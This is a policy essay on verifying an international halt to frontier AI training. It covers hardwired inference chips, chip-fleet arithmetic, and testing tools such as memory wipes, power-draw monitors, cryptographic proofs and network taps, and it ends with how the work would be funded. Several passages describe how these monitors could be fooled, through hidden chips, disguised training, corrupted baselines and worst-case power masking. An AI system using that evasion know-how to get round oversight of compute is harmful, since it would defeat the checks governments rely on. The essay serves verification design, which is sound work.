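The HC1 is good evidence that a company can make a chip whose owner can't replace the model, but weak evidence that such chips could soon replace those that run frontier models. Its model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old, and Taalas stores the weights in a very compact format that makes the answers worse. The company planned a second chip with a better format for late 2026 or early 2027. A model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips at the HC1's density, and *Hardwired* describes splitting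 a frontier model across many chips as a much harder engineering problem.

Taalas says it can ship cards about two months after it receives a new model, because it has to change only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers. If that is true, factories could start making chips for approved models soon after the halt began. But someone could also put an unapproved model on the same base chip in two months, so inspectors would have to check the factory's designs as well as count the chips. Taalas's HC1 chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so controls on those two supplies wouldn't help prevent unapproved production.

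The HC1's working memory can also hold small add-ons that adjust the model's behavior. Engineers would presumably train these on other hardware, and a strict agreement would have to cover them too.

A halt on training would make these chips more attractive to buyers. The Mint article points out that few companies want a chip with one model in it while better models keep appearing. But it also warns that developers of frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

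Withdrawing a model would become more expensive. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Amazon, OpenAI and Google have already published procedures for retiring models or the services that run them. If regulators found a dangerous flaw in a model etched into millions of chips, the owners would have to throw the chips away. Regulators might hesitate to order that, so they should approve such a model only after long public use.

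### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Consider a fleet of 100 units, where a unit is a fixed amount of computing power. Owners retire 20% of the fleet each year, and factories can make 50 new units a year. Governable chips become available after two years. All of these numbers are assumptions.

If the factories keep making ordinary chips for two years, the fleet grows to 130 units after one year and 154 after two. The factories then switch to governable chips, and after four years the fleet has 99 ordinary units and 90 governable ones, so 48% are governable. If the factories instead make nothing for the first two years, the fleet shrinks to 80 units and then 64. After four years it has 41 ordinary units and the same 90 governable ones, so 69% are governable.

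| Production rule | Smallest fleet at any year's end | Total after four years | Ordinary training-capable chips after four years | Governable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI chips | 41 | 41 | 41 | 0% |
| Ordinary chips, all sent to monitored sites | 130 | 189 | 189 | 0% |
| Ordinary chips for two years, then governable chips | 130 | 189 | 99 | 48% |
| Nothing for two years, then governable chips | 64 | 131 | 41 | 69% |

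The two-year stop reduces production by 100 units, and a permanent stop reduces it by 200 over the four years. At the end of the second year, users have 36% less compute than when the halt began, and 58% less than if production had continued. The two-year stop reduces users' compute by 42% when the fleets at the end of each of the four years are added together. If governable chips ran models far more efficiently than ordinary ones, as Taalas claims for its chip, services would recover faster than estimated here.

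If design delays meant that the governable chips arrived after three years instead of two, their share of the fleet after four years would be only 27% with continued production and 55% with a stop. Owners would also probably keep old chips longer if they couldn't buy replacements. If they retired only 10% of them a year during a two-year stop, the governable share after four years would be 63% instead of 69%.

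The hardwired pause depends on governments scrapping old chips, because too many would remain if they only waited for the chips to wear out. If 20% of the remaining chips wore out each year and factories made no more, about nine million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents would be left after four years and 2.4 million after ten.

If governments scrapped every ordinary chip at the end of the fourth year, both paths that switch to governable chips would leave the same 90 units. Continuing production would then have given users more compute in the meantime without lasting harm to the halt. The two-year stop would limit the damage if the halt collapsed before the scrapping was complete. It would also make the scrapping easier, since governments would have to compensate owners for 41 units instead of 99.

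### The danger of a growing stock

The main objection to making ordinary chips during a halt is that they could be used for training as soon as the halt collapsed. Each country would then have more computing power for training than when the halt began, and better algorithms to use it with.

In the fleet example, suppose training becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year and the halt collapses after four years. If the factories had kept producing chips as usual, the fleet could do about 9.5 times as much training as the original fleet. If they had stopped for two years and then made inference-only chips, it could do only about twice as much. Progress would probably be faster than before in either case, but ordinary production would leave much less time to react.

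In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows how growing compute could weaken a halt even before it collapses. Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind when the pause begins. If the follower starts training secretly on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader has to notice early enough to act before those 12 months are up.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, and that four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. After two years the follower has 16 times as much compute, and its own research is about four times as fast. It can catch up in 5.74 months, although neither country has broken the agreement and the gap between their models is unchanged. The shorter warning requires more monitoring, which in the main example becomes too expensive to be worthwhile for both countries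 after 18.9 months.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A's five-year pause would need much better terms than the main example has. Gan presents these figures as illustrations that rest on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, so the mechanism is more credible than the dates. In the fleet example, continued production increases compute by only 54% in two years, so the warning time would shrink much more slowly. If production stopped and chips wore out, the warning time in such a model should grow.

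A large stock of chips could also delay a planned restart. If lifting the ban would let several countries train models far larger than any before, each might fear the sudden jump and prefer to keep the halt. The parties could restart under a low limit on training, but only that limit would then prevent the jump, so they would need to be very confident in the checks on compliance.

### Three ways to reduce the danger

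Inference-only chips are the strongest answer, because they add compute that nobody can quickly use for training. A country that left the agreement could still use them to run AI systems that write code and design experiments, or to generate data for training models on its remaining ordinary chips. *AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, argues that existing models already speed up the development of their successors. A halt that begins with more capable models therefore leaves less time before someone reaches dangerous capabilities.

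More inference can also make a model more capable during the halt. *The Closing Window* notes that current models can improve their results by working longer on a problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes powers to restrict inference, for example to prevent uncontrolled automated AI research. A government that chose inference-only chips would still need some control over what large clusters of them were used for.

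Monitored sites give much less protection. Each government knows where the other's new chips are and learns quickly when inspectors lose access, but the host government can still expel the inspectors and start training. Five million H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed could perform the 5 × 10^27 FLOP of the larger run in 29 days. In practice no country could use all its chips on one run, but even several months would leave little time to organize sanctions. Retrofits that cut the fast links between groups of chips would add some delay, since engineers would have to restore the links first.

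The remaining answer is the AI Futures Project's "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's chips after a breach. A country that expected to lose its chips would gain little from leaving the halt. The simplest arrangement might be to place data centers where a rival could easily attack them, or to let foreign inspectors install equipment that could disable the chips.

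Agreed destruction would have to be almost complete. If a country held five million H100-equivalents and its rival destroyed 95% of them, the country would still have 250,000. The rival would also have to act within weeks and on good evidence. Tests can fail for harmless reasons, and no government should destroy another's data centers over an unexplained error. A reversible step such as cutting power or refusing new licenses would be a better first response, though the host government could try to undo either.

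Hidden chips weaken the threat of mutual destruction. A cheater with 100,000 secret chips has only a small share of the world's compute while both countries keep millions in declared sites. If a dispute led each side to destroy the other's declared chips, the cheater would have most of what remained, so it might want the destruction to happen. The threat is also unequal, because China has much less AI hardware than the United States and would lose less. Agreed destruction could help deter an open breach, but only after a thorough search for hidden chips.

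The safest policy would therefore stop production of ordinary chips at the start, allow inference-only chips once engineers have shown that nobody can practically train on them, and scrap the old stock on a published schedule. This would be unpopular, because users would lose a third of their compute before the new chips arrived. A government that couldn't accept this loss could allow production of ordinary chips for a short, fixed period, with every chip going to a monitored site already retrofitted for inference.

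### Dismantling the supply chain

Some advocates of a halt would get rid of all advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay on Substack, proposes that governments compensate the companies and buy back undeclared chips, perhaps at well above their market price. Governments might also have to watch people with the relevant skills in case they tried to rebuild the industry in secret.

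The essay argues that consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. It also argues that the alternatives could be worse. If dangerous AI gradually became cheap to build, governments might drift into mass surveillance to find it. If a disaster surprised them, they might bomb data centers and risk a world war. Dismantling becomes less effective every year as chips and powerful open models spread, so the essay's argument favors acting early.

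This would be the best protection against an open breach. Scher and colleagues estimated that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the chips and supply chain, but perhaps weeks to put monitored chips back to work. Buybacks might also bring in chips that inspectors had missed, because owners would have a reason to come forward. They would work better on private owners than on a government that was hiding chips.

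But dismantling would give up nearly all the benefits of existing AI, and keeping those benefits is a large part of what makes a halt tolerable. Dismantling would also be hard to confine to AI. One reader asked whether the proposal meant closing TSMC entirely, since according to the essay people would keep buying phones, but it also mentions shutting the mines that supply high-quality silicon. The same factories make advanced processors for phones and for AI, so governments would have to dismantle selected production lines or accept much wider shortages.

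A small hidden cluster would also become far more valuable. Without legal AI chips, 10,000 secret ones could give their owner capabilities that nobody else could match or use in defense. Governments would have to keep searching for hidden chips, with less compute of their own to help.

Dismantling chip factories and AI hardware suits a halt meant to last decades better than one meant to end when verification is ready. Engineers need working factories to make governable chips and some modern AI hardware to develop and test the monitoring. Destroying both might make a long halt much more secure, but governments would have to rebuild part of the industry before they could finish the verification tools needed to end the halt.

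## Testing the tools without frontier training

During a ban on frontier training, engineers can't test the verification tools on the runs they are meant to check. Rival governments would need other evidence that the tools work before they restarted training.

Engineers can test a component, such as a sensor or a memory check, with a few chips on a bench. Showing that it works across a whole data center is harder. If each chip caused a false alarm once a week, 100,000 chips would cause one about every six seconds. And a system that works at full scale while the operator cooperates may still fail if the operator resists it with a government's help. Most published results so far concern components.

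### Wiping a server's memory

*Memory Wipes* describes the engineering firm Amodo Design's first tests of one such component, a provable memory wipe. Regular wipes would stop a server from keeping a partly trained model between checks. The server fills its memory with values calculated from a starting number that the verifier chooses. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the answers are right, the server must have stored the values, which leaves no room for anything else.

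The calculation is slow because every stored value has to be hard to recompute. To fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) with 4.4 billion such values, the processor would have to calculate about 9.1 trillion values, which would take 61 hours. Amodo Design shortened this by dividing the memory into smaller pieces and filling them in parallel. From speeds measured on an Nvidia H200 and a 32-core processor, the firm estimates that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks. Wiping it once a day would take about 3% of the hardware's time.

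Amodo Design's main estimate of about 24 hours for a GB200 system is based on the time needed to fill its disks. The firm filled a one-terabyte drive in about 95 minutes, with write speed dropping sharply after roughly the first 12 gigabytes. At 95 minutes per terabyte, filling a system with 15 terabytes of storage would take roughly 24 hours. Filling 15 such drives at once would take about 95 minutes, if engineers could do it, and the firm plans to look into this. It is also considering data centers that keep the disks apart from the servers.

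Amodo Design has carried out the full wiping procedure only on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. It has not wiped a whole rack, although one reader in July 2026 took the results to mean that doing so takes 24 hours and leaves more than 100 terabytes unwiped. The firm expects that a stripped-down operating system could leave less than one gibibyte unwiped on larger machines, though that system would still have to include the software that GPUs need. The firm also corrected its first published figures, which had left out part of the security requirement. The idea looks workable, but the timings for real AI servers are still estimates.

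### What electricity use reveals

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor to record the current flowing to a GPU for 23.4 hours while the GPU was idle, running models or training them. The monitor was a statistical model fitted only to the permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

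These are very good results for a component. Catching 188 out of 188 is strong evidence that the monitor misses fewer than about 2% of episodes like those in the test. But one false alarm every 8.8 hours per GPU would mean about 270,000 a day in a data center with 100,000 GPUs. A single false alarm is too few to estimate the rate, but even a rate a thousand times lower would mean 270 a day. Engineers would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, as chips should during a large training run.

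The monitor also depends on a reliable recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, an obvious failure. A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The parties would have to supervise the initial recording as carefully as the monitoring that follows.

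*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), from the month before, reached a much less encouraging result about electricity. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could fail to rule out if the operator did everything possible to mislead the verifier. From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading ruled out nothing useful. They also found that an operator could hide at least 41% in practice. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

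The two results are compatible. Kimpson measured how a detector performed against five chosen disguises, while the earlier study calculated a limit that covers disguises nobody has tried. Rival governments should give more weight to the limit. In the earlier example of a data center with 100,000 chips, 5.9% is 5,900 chips, which would need more than four and a half years to match what the full cluster does in 100 days. That limit would be useful if it also held for newer chips, but it depends mostly on repeating the work, because power readings alone would allow far too much disguised computing.

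### Repeating outputs and proving them

Repeating work is a fair test only if an honest operator's results match the second time. The AI company Thinking Machines reportedly accepts a slowdown of about 5% to make its training exactly repeatable, which suggests that the slowdown is tolerable. But no published trial appears to have measured how often an honest operator's results would fail to match across a whole data center. The parties need that number to decide how many unexplained alarms they can accept.

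Cryptographic proofs, which would remove the need to repeat the work, have improved quickly. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). One H100 handled about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 seconds.

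Producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Even at the higher figure, proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to total GPU time.

However, FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models with rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the developers scored 192 normally produced replies, and none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest company that ran its model normally would therefore fail a strict check. Either the company would have to serve customers with the whole-number version, or the parties would have to accept a looser check that gives less assurance.

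FlashProve's developers also don't promise that their paper, formal proofs and code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. FlashProve covers only inference, so it would be useful during the halt but would not show that anyone could check a large training run afterwards.

### Network taps without a field trial

Network taps, which record fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster, have been tested even less as a complete system. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost. Optical taps on the internal links, which carry a training run's traffic, would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%.

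Many of the parts already exist. Automated trading networks, including one at the German stock exchange, use taps built from reprogrammable chips, and such hardware can process 800 gigabits a second or more. But a stock exchange has one owner, who can trust the equipment. Engineers have also built devices that remove hidden signals from network traffic, but these too serve a single party who trusts the device.

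The internal links are harder to tap. Splitting the light in an optical cable weakens the signal, and engineers don't yet know whether they would have to amplify it. Copper cables can't be split passively, and Cankaya expects that manufacturing taps for them would require at least a year of lead time.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their design for a data center's outside connections in a few months. Cankaya has called for pilot projects, beginning with a data center retrofitted for inference only, but no field trial appears to have taken place. David (in Somerville) concludes in a December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), that the tools aren't ready to deploy. David claims no expertise, but the published test results support the conclusion.

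### Tests that a ban would still allow

A ban on frontier training limits the total computation in a run but need not limit how many chips run at once. Engineers could therefore run tests on many chips for a short time or on a few chips for a long time. The following examples again assume H100s at 40% of peak speed.

| Test | Chips and duration | Total FLOP | Main thing it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
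| One mock violation | 1,000 for an hour | 1.4 × 10^21 | How often the checks would miss one |
| 299 mock violations | 1,000 for an hour each | 4.3 × 10^23 | Tricks the testers didn't think of |
| Small, long run | 100 for 100 days | 3.5 × 10^23 | Traffic among thousands of chips |
| Large, short run | 100,000 for six hours | 8.6 × 10^23 | Faults that build up over weeks |
| Frontier run | 100,000 for 100 days | 3.5 × 10^26 | (banned during the halt) |

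All the tests stay below the strict limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, but the treaty would require approval and monitoring for most of them.

A small, long run would test whether the checks can follow one training job from its first saved version to its last, through crashes and restarts. Inspectors would need that tracking to distinguish ten permitted runs from one forbidden run. A large, short run would test whether taps keep up when every chip exchanges data at once. Neither would show what happens when a large system runs for months and small errors accumulate, but together they would probably expose most engineering faults.

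Mock violations are the best way to measure how often the checks work. A small authorized team would start forbidden jobs inside a data center that normally runs models, without telling the inspectors on duty when. If the checks caught all 59 of 59 jobs, the parties could be 95% confident that the checks catch at least 95% of such jobs. To show a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the checks would have to catch 299 jobs without a miss. The results would apply only to the kinds of violation the team tried, and a job on 1,000 chips may look different from one on 100,000.

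Large inference workloads, which continue legally during the halt, are good for measuring false alarms. A data center that serves millions of people has faults, software updates and strange requests that no laboratory would think to imitate. Cankaya argues that testing has to identify the typical false alarms and their causes before anyone relies on the system. Testers could do this during a few months of ordinary service at several sites, but they would learn little about whether the tools can follow training.

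Recordings of past frontier runs could help test the tools for checking training, if developers make them before the halt. Developers could keep power readings, samples of network traffic and saved versions of the model from their last large runs, and engineers could later feed these to the checking software. Developers could not record everything, because 100,000 chips each sending data over a 400-gigabit link at full speed would produce five petabytes a second. Replaying recordings also would not test the taps that collect the data, and a rival might suspect the developer of editing the recordings. Recordings would be much more convincing if they came from an instrument that both sides had installed during the original run.

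The parties can learn little from these tests about an operator who resists. To learn more, they need skilled teams who try to defeat the complete system on a replica, with full knowledge of its design and plenty of time, because a real cheater could also practice in secret on a replica. Cankaya wants critics to attack the design on paper before anyone attacks hardware in a laboratory. The paper stage is inexpensive and can start now.

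Teams from rival governments would have the strongest motive to look hard for weaknesses, but a government whose team found one might keep it secret for its own use. The same weakness would also let its rival cheat, so a government that fears its rival's cheating more than it wants to cheat has a reason to report it. Paying independent teams for each flaw they disclose would reduce the reliance on governments to report what they find. A failed attack would still prove only that a particular team did not succeed in the time it had.

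### How rival states tested nuclear monitoring

Scientists faced a similar problem in showing that they could monitor limits on nuclear tests. In 1976, governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could pool their earthquake readings to detect underground explosions. The group organized three large technical tests, the first in 1984 and the second in 1991, each involving more than 30 countries. In the 1991 test, four data centers on three continents analyzed the readings in parallel. This proved cumbersome, so the experts redesigned the system around a single center. The third test began in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating a complete ban, and the ban's monitoring network grew out of that test.

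In an AI version of these tests, inspectors from several countries would exchange records and alarms from many data centers for a few months. The centers could simply run models for customers. No country would have to agree to a halt first, and the exercise would reveal failures that bench tests miss, such as incompatible records and slow replies. The experts in Geneva started eight years before their first full test and 20 years before governments signed the ban. An AI halt could not allow nearly that much time.

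Seismologists had better test signals than AI inspectors would have. Earthquakes produced thousands of signals a year, many of them similar enough to explosions to test the instruments, and several countries were still exploding nuclear devices during the group's work. AI inspectors could observe harmless inference constantly, but most of it resembles a large training run less closely than an earthquake resembles a nuclear explosion.

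The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. It had not entered into force, partly because American officials doubted that distant seismic readings could accurately measure the size of Soviet explosions. The rock under the two countries' test sites carried shock waves differently, so equal explosions could produce unequal readings.

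The two governments therefore let each other's scientists measure explosions at their test sites. In August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans favored a cable that was buried close to the explosion and crushed by the shock wave as it spread, while the Soviet side favored seismic instruments. The teams used both methods at both sites, so they could compare them on the same explosion. The treaty entered into force in 1990, with a new protocol that included on-site measurement.

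For AI, the counterpart would be a training run of known size in each country. The visiting team would use its own instruments, without seeing the host's records, to estimate how much computation the run used, whether it continued an earlier run, and what kind of training it was. The two sides would then compare the estimates with the records. Like the 1988 experiment, this would show how accurate the instruments are when the host cooperates, but very little about how well they detect evasion.

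The 1988 explosions were within the treaty's limit, so nobody needed an exemption. AI tests wouldn't need one either if the two countries measured each other's training runs before a halt, while companies are still carrying out frontier training. This is the easiest solution. It would take little extra computing, and an instrument that had measured even one real frontier run on each side would have a much better record at the start of the halt than one tested only on small clusters. But governments would have to cooperate before they had agreed to stop, and at least one instrument would have to be working by then.

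### Calibration runs during the halt

If the halt begins first, the parties could exempt a few supervised frontier runs. The main argument for this is that complicated systems often fail in ways that tests of their parts don't predict. Inspectors would practice on a real run, investigate real alarms and discover whether records from thousands of machines still agree after two months. Political leaders would also find it easier to trust a system that had correctly measured a rival's run on the rival's territory.

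There are serious objections to testing the tools on an ordinary frontier run. It would produce a more capable model, which the halt is meant to prevent, and the model's owner would gain an advantage even if the model stayed locked up. The run would also keep a large cluster connected and its engineers in practice, so the host could openly resume training sooner if it left the agreement. Each side might also keep finding reasons to ask for another run, which could turn the exemption into a training program.

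A few runs would also provide little statistical evidence. If the checks caught a violation in each of three calibration runs, they could still be missing as many as 63% of such violations, at 95% confidence. Calibration runs can expose a gross failure or help correct a biased instrument, but estimating how often the checks succeed requires hundreds of small mock violations.

The parties could remove much of the danger by training on random data, which would produce a model useless to the host. Seismologists made a similar substitution after the ban on nuclear explosions, when they calibrated their instruments with chemical explosions, including a five-tonne blast in the Dead Sea in 1999. The verifier would supply the starting number from which both sides generate the data, and the chips would do nearly the same arithmetic and exchange nearly the same traffic as in a real run. These runs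 would not test any rule about capabilities or training data. For models that send different kinds of text to different groups of chips, random data might also spread the work unrealistically.

Repeating an old run would be more realistic. Before the halt, a developer would hand over hashes of several saved versions of an existing model. During the halt, it would rerun part or all of that model's training while the rival's team measured it. If the resulting model matched the recorded hash, everyone would know that the run had produced nothing new. This would work only if the original training were exactly repeatable, so developers would have to plan for it before the halt. Engineers could still learn something about running large clusters efficiently, but much less than from training a new model.

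Neither substitute is worth the risk until the tools have passed the smaller tests, because a full-scale run with unfinished taps would mostly give the host practice. After that, one repeated run in each country seems a reasonable exemption, with inspectors from both sides present and an end date fixed in advance. Calibration doesn't require a new frontier model. The first licensed run after the halt will be a further test in any case, so the parties should keep it smaller than the largest run completed before the halt to limit the harm from any mistake by the inspectors.

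## Who pays for the work

Building and testing verification tools takes engineers and current AI servers, and inspectors would need salaries for as long as the agreement lasted. This is cheap compared with what companies now spend on AI. But the companies would probably spend much less once a halt began, and a government looking for savings could easily cut inspections that had never found anything.

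### What the parts cost

Research and prototypes are probably the smallest expense. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published 23 recommendations on preparing for the automation of AI research. It says one state-of-the-art AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP also proposes a contest that would give each team a cluster of less than about one megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with about 200,000 GPUs, cost $9.3 billion, or $46,500 per GPU. At that price, five maximum-size clusters would cost about $230 million, though IFP expects AI companies to donate much of the hardware.

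One published estimate, from Plan A's proponents, is that the initial hardware for data centers would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that the equipment would add "maybe 0.1–1%" to the cost of each new data center. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give these numbers, without showing a calculation, in their summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

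The two numbers are at least consistent. At Colossus prices, the world's 22 million H100-equivalents would have cost about $1 trillion, and 0.1–1% of that is $1 billion to $10 billion. The $1 trillion estimate is probably too high, because newer chips offer more speed per dollar.

The closest published basis for the percentage is Cankaya's study of network taps, although it is unclear whether Plan A used it. Cankaya prices the taps on a large data center's outside connections at $885,000. That covers about 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The estimate allows for 100 times the expected traffic. Taps on the optical links between AI chips would add 0.2–1.5% of the data center's cost, and taps on the links to storage would add another 0.3–0.5%.

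All three kinds of tap together would therefore cost a data center about 0.5–2%, or $47 million to $187 million for one like Colossus 1. The upper end is twice the top of the range given for Plan A. Plan A's range looks reasonable for a data center that only runs models and needs few internal taps, but it may be too low for one licensed to train them.

Lost computing time could cost more than the taps. The daily memory wipes that Amodo Design studied would take up about 3% of the hardware's time, worth about $280 million over the life of a $9.3 billion data center. Cankaya assumes, generously, that a group of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day from running models. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 GPUs would earn back the price of its outside taps in about 16 minutes, so its operator would care far more about whether the taps ever interrupted service than about their price.

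The cost also depends on the number of sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that companies will be able to split training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They conclude that some agreements could use existing hardware while others would need "major investments". One of their schemes would require building and guarding a separate data center, verified by both sides, where computers could check confidential records.

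Redesigned chips are the hardest part to price. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose building verification mechanisms directly into AI chips, partly because they consider methods that rely only on cryptography "egregiously expensive". FlashProve has since made proofs of a small random sample affordable, at least for inference. The price of a redesigned chip depends heavily on how many are made. If the design work cost $1 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add $200 to each of five million chips but $2,000 to each of 500,000. A halt that restricted production would therefore raise the cost per chip. Cankaya's system avoids this expense because engineers could in principle build it from existing components.

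The inspectorate would probably cost the most over time. In the earlier example, the United States and China each needed 2,500 people to cover 50 sites in the other country. If each person cost $200,000 a year, including travel and support, the two countries would together pay $1 billion a year. IFP's proposed budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI, is about $457,000 per employee. At that rate, the inspectors would cost $2.3 billion a year.

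Over a five-year halt, the inspectors would cost $5 billion to $11.5 billion. With $5 billion for equipment and $200 million a year for research, the total would be about $11 billion to $17.5 billion, or $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion a year. This excludes the cost of redesigned chips and of searching for hidden chips.

### Who pays now

Present spending must be tiny by comparison. IFP says that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI computing. At CAISI's spending per employee, they would cost about $23 million a year. The real total could be lower, since many of them work for small organizations, or higher if much of the spending goes to expensive hardware.

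Some of the money comes from philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed what to build first. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the participants mostly agreed on a minimum working system, but describes the field as short of talent and funding. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he recommended grants for Plan A's monitoring technology, but gives no amounts. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project may offer "relatively significant monetary prizes" for follow-up research, including on verification.

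Small firms do much of the engineering. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that would combine network taps with repeated computations. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. A large company such as Anthropic can pay for work like FlashProve out of its research budget, but it will favor tools that also help it sell AI services.

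Public money is available in principle. The US National Science Foundation has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to its X-Labs program, which supports organizations working on problems too large for ordinary university laboratories. IFP suggests using some of it for verification, which would not require Congress to approve new funding. Verification projects would still have to compete with projects in other fields for the money.

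Cankaya found that, at the time of the workshop, China had almost no research community working on treaty verification and its wider AI safety field was only beginning to form. Nearly all the visible funding is therefore Western, which could become a problem when the two countries have to agree on equipment.

### The Institute for Progress proposals

IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would have verification tools ready before they are needed. Governments, companies and donors would contribute. The consortium would set technical goals, award grants, arrange access to AI servers and eventually coordinate construction of a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify. IFP says no existing organization has this job. Donors could set up the consortium alone, but IFP thinks leading AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government takes charge.

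IFP recommends prizes for problems with a clear finishing point. A sponsor pays only if someone succeeds, so it can set an ambitious goal without risking much money. A 2010 US law already lets federal agencies run such competitions with private funding. As its precedent, IFP cites ZPrize, an industry-funded competition to speed up cryptographic proofs. ZPrize paid out more than $4 million, and all the entries are public. The winning methods were on average 2.3 to 11.3 times faster, depending on the category, with one gain of 150 times.

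Prizes work less well for tools that need months of access to expensive hardware. For these, IFP proposes a larger contest in which each team gets a computing cluster. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, and sponsors would reward teams that cheated undetected or proved that another team had cheated. National AI institutes, including Britain's, could enter alongside companies. IFP warns that even this contest would be a weaker test than an attack by a powerful state.

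IFP also recommends a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes. During the Cold War, the agency, then called ARPA, ran a similar effort called Project Vela, which developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. IFP wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to work in parallel with the consortium because it thinks the need is urgent enough to justify several attempts at once.

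IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 employees for CAISI as a whole. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. Verification would receive only part of this money, since CAISI would also test models, advise senior officials and place staff inside AI companies.

These proposals would fund preparation well. They would probably multiply the present research effort several times, at a cost that is small for the federal government. But they would not pay for equipment beyond the pilot data center or for a standing force of inspectors. Those larger expenses would arise only if governments agreed to a halt.

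### Raising the money during a halt

Governments could pay directly, with each contributing according to its wealth or its share of the world's AI chips. If the United States and China split the higher estimate evenly, each would pay $1.75 billion a year, a very small part of either country's military budget. Direct payment is the only practical way to fund the search for hidden chips, since no government would let an international fund oversee its intelligence agencies. The main weakness is that legislatures usually decide budgets one year at a time. A government could also delay its payments to pressure the inspectorate while still claiming to support the agreement.

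A charge on investment would put the cost on the companies building data centers. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. A charge of 0.5% would raise about $3.6 billion, slightly more than the higher estimate of yearly costs. If a halt cut investment by half, the charge would raise $1.8 billion, less than the lower estimate. Governments would have to double the rate to 1% to make up the loss.

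Investment could easily fall by more than half, because many of these data centers make sense only if companies expect to train and sell better models. A charge on chip sales would be even less reliable. If governments stopped all production of AI chips for two years, the charge would raise nothing during that time, when engineers would need most of the money to build and install the monitoring equipment.

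Governments could also require each operator to pay for its own monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses. Funding would adjust automatically as data centers open, close or move. Operators would also have a reason to concentrate their chips in fewer places, because some monitoring costs don't depend on the number of chips. A site with ten guard posts needs 50 people, who would cost $10 million a year at $200,000 each, whether it holds 2,000 chips or 200,000. But an operator that chose the monitoring equipment would have a reason to pick whatever was cheapest or easiest to evade. The operator should therefore pay, while the verifier selects and buys its own instruments.

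The fourth possibility is a charge on the revenue from running models. Because inference continues during a halt, this revenue is likely to hold up better than investment, and it could grow as companies move chips from training to inference. At Cankaya's assumed prices, a data center with 200,000 GPUs would earn $28.5 billion a year. A 1% charge would raise $285 million, enough to pay for even the most expensive set of taps in one year. If the data center earned a tenth as much, the charge would take more than six years to pay for them.

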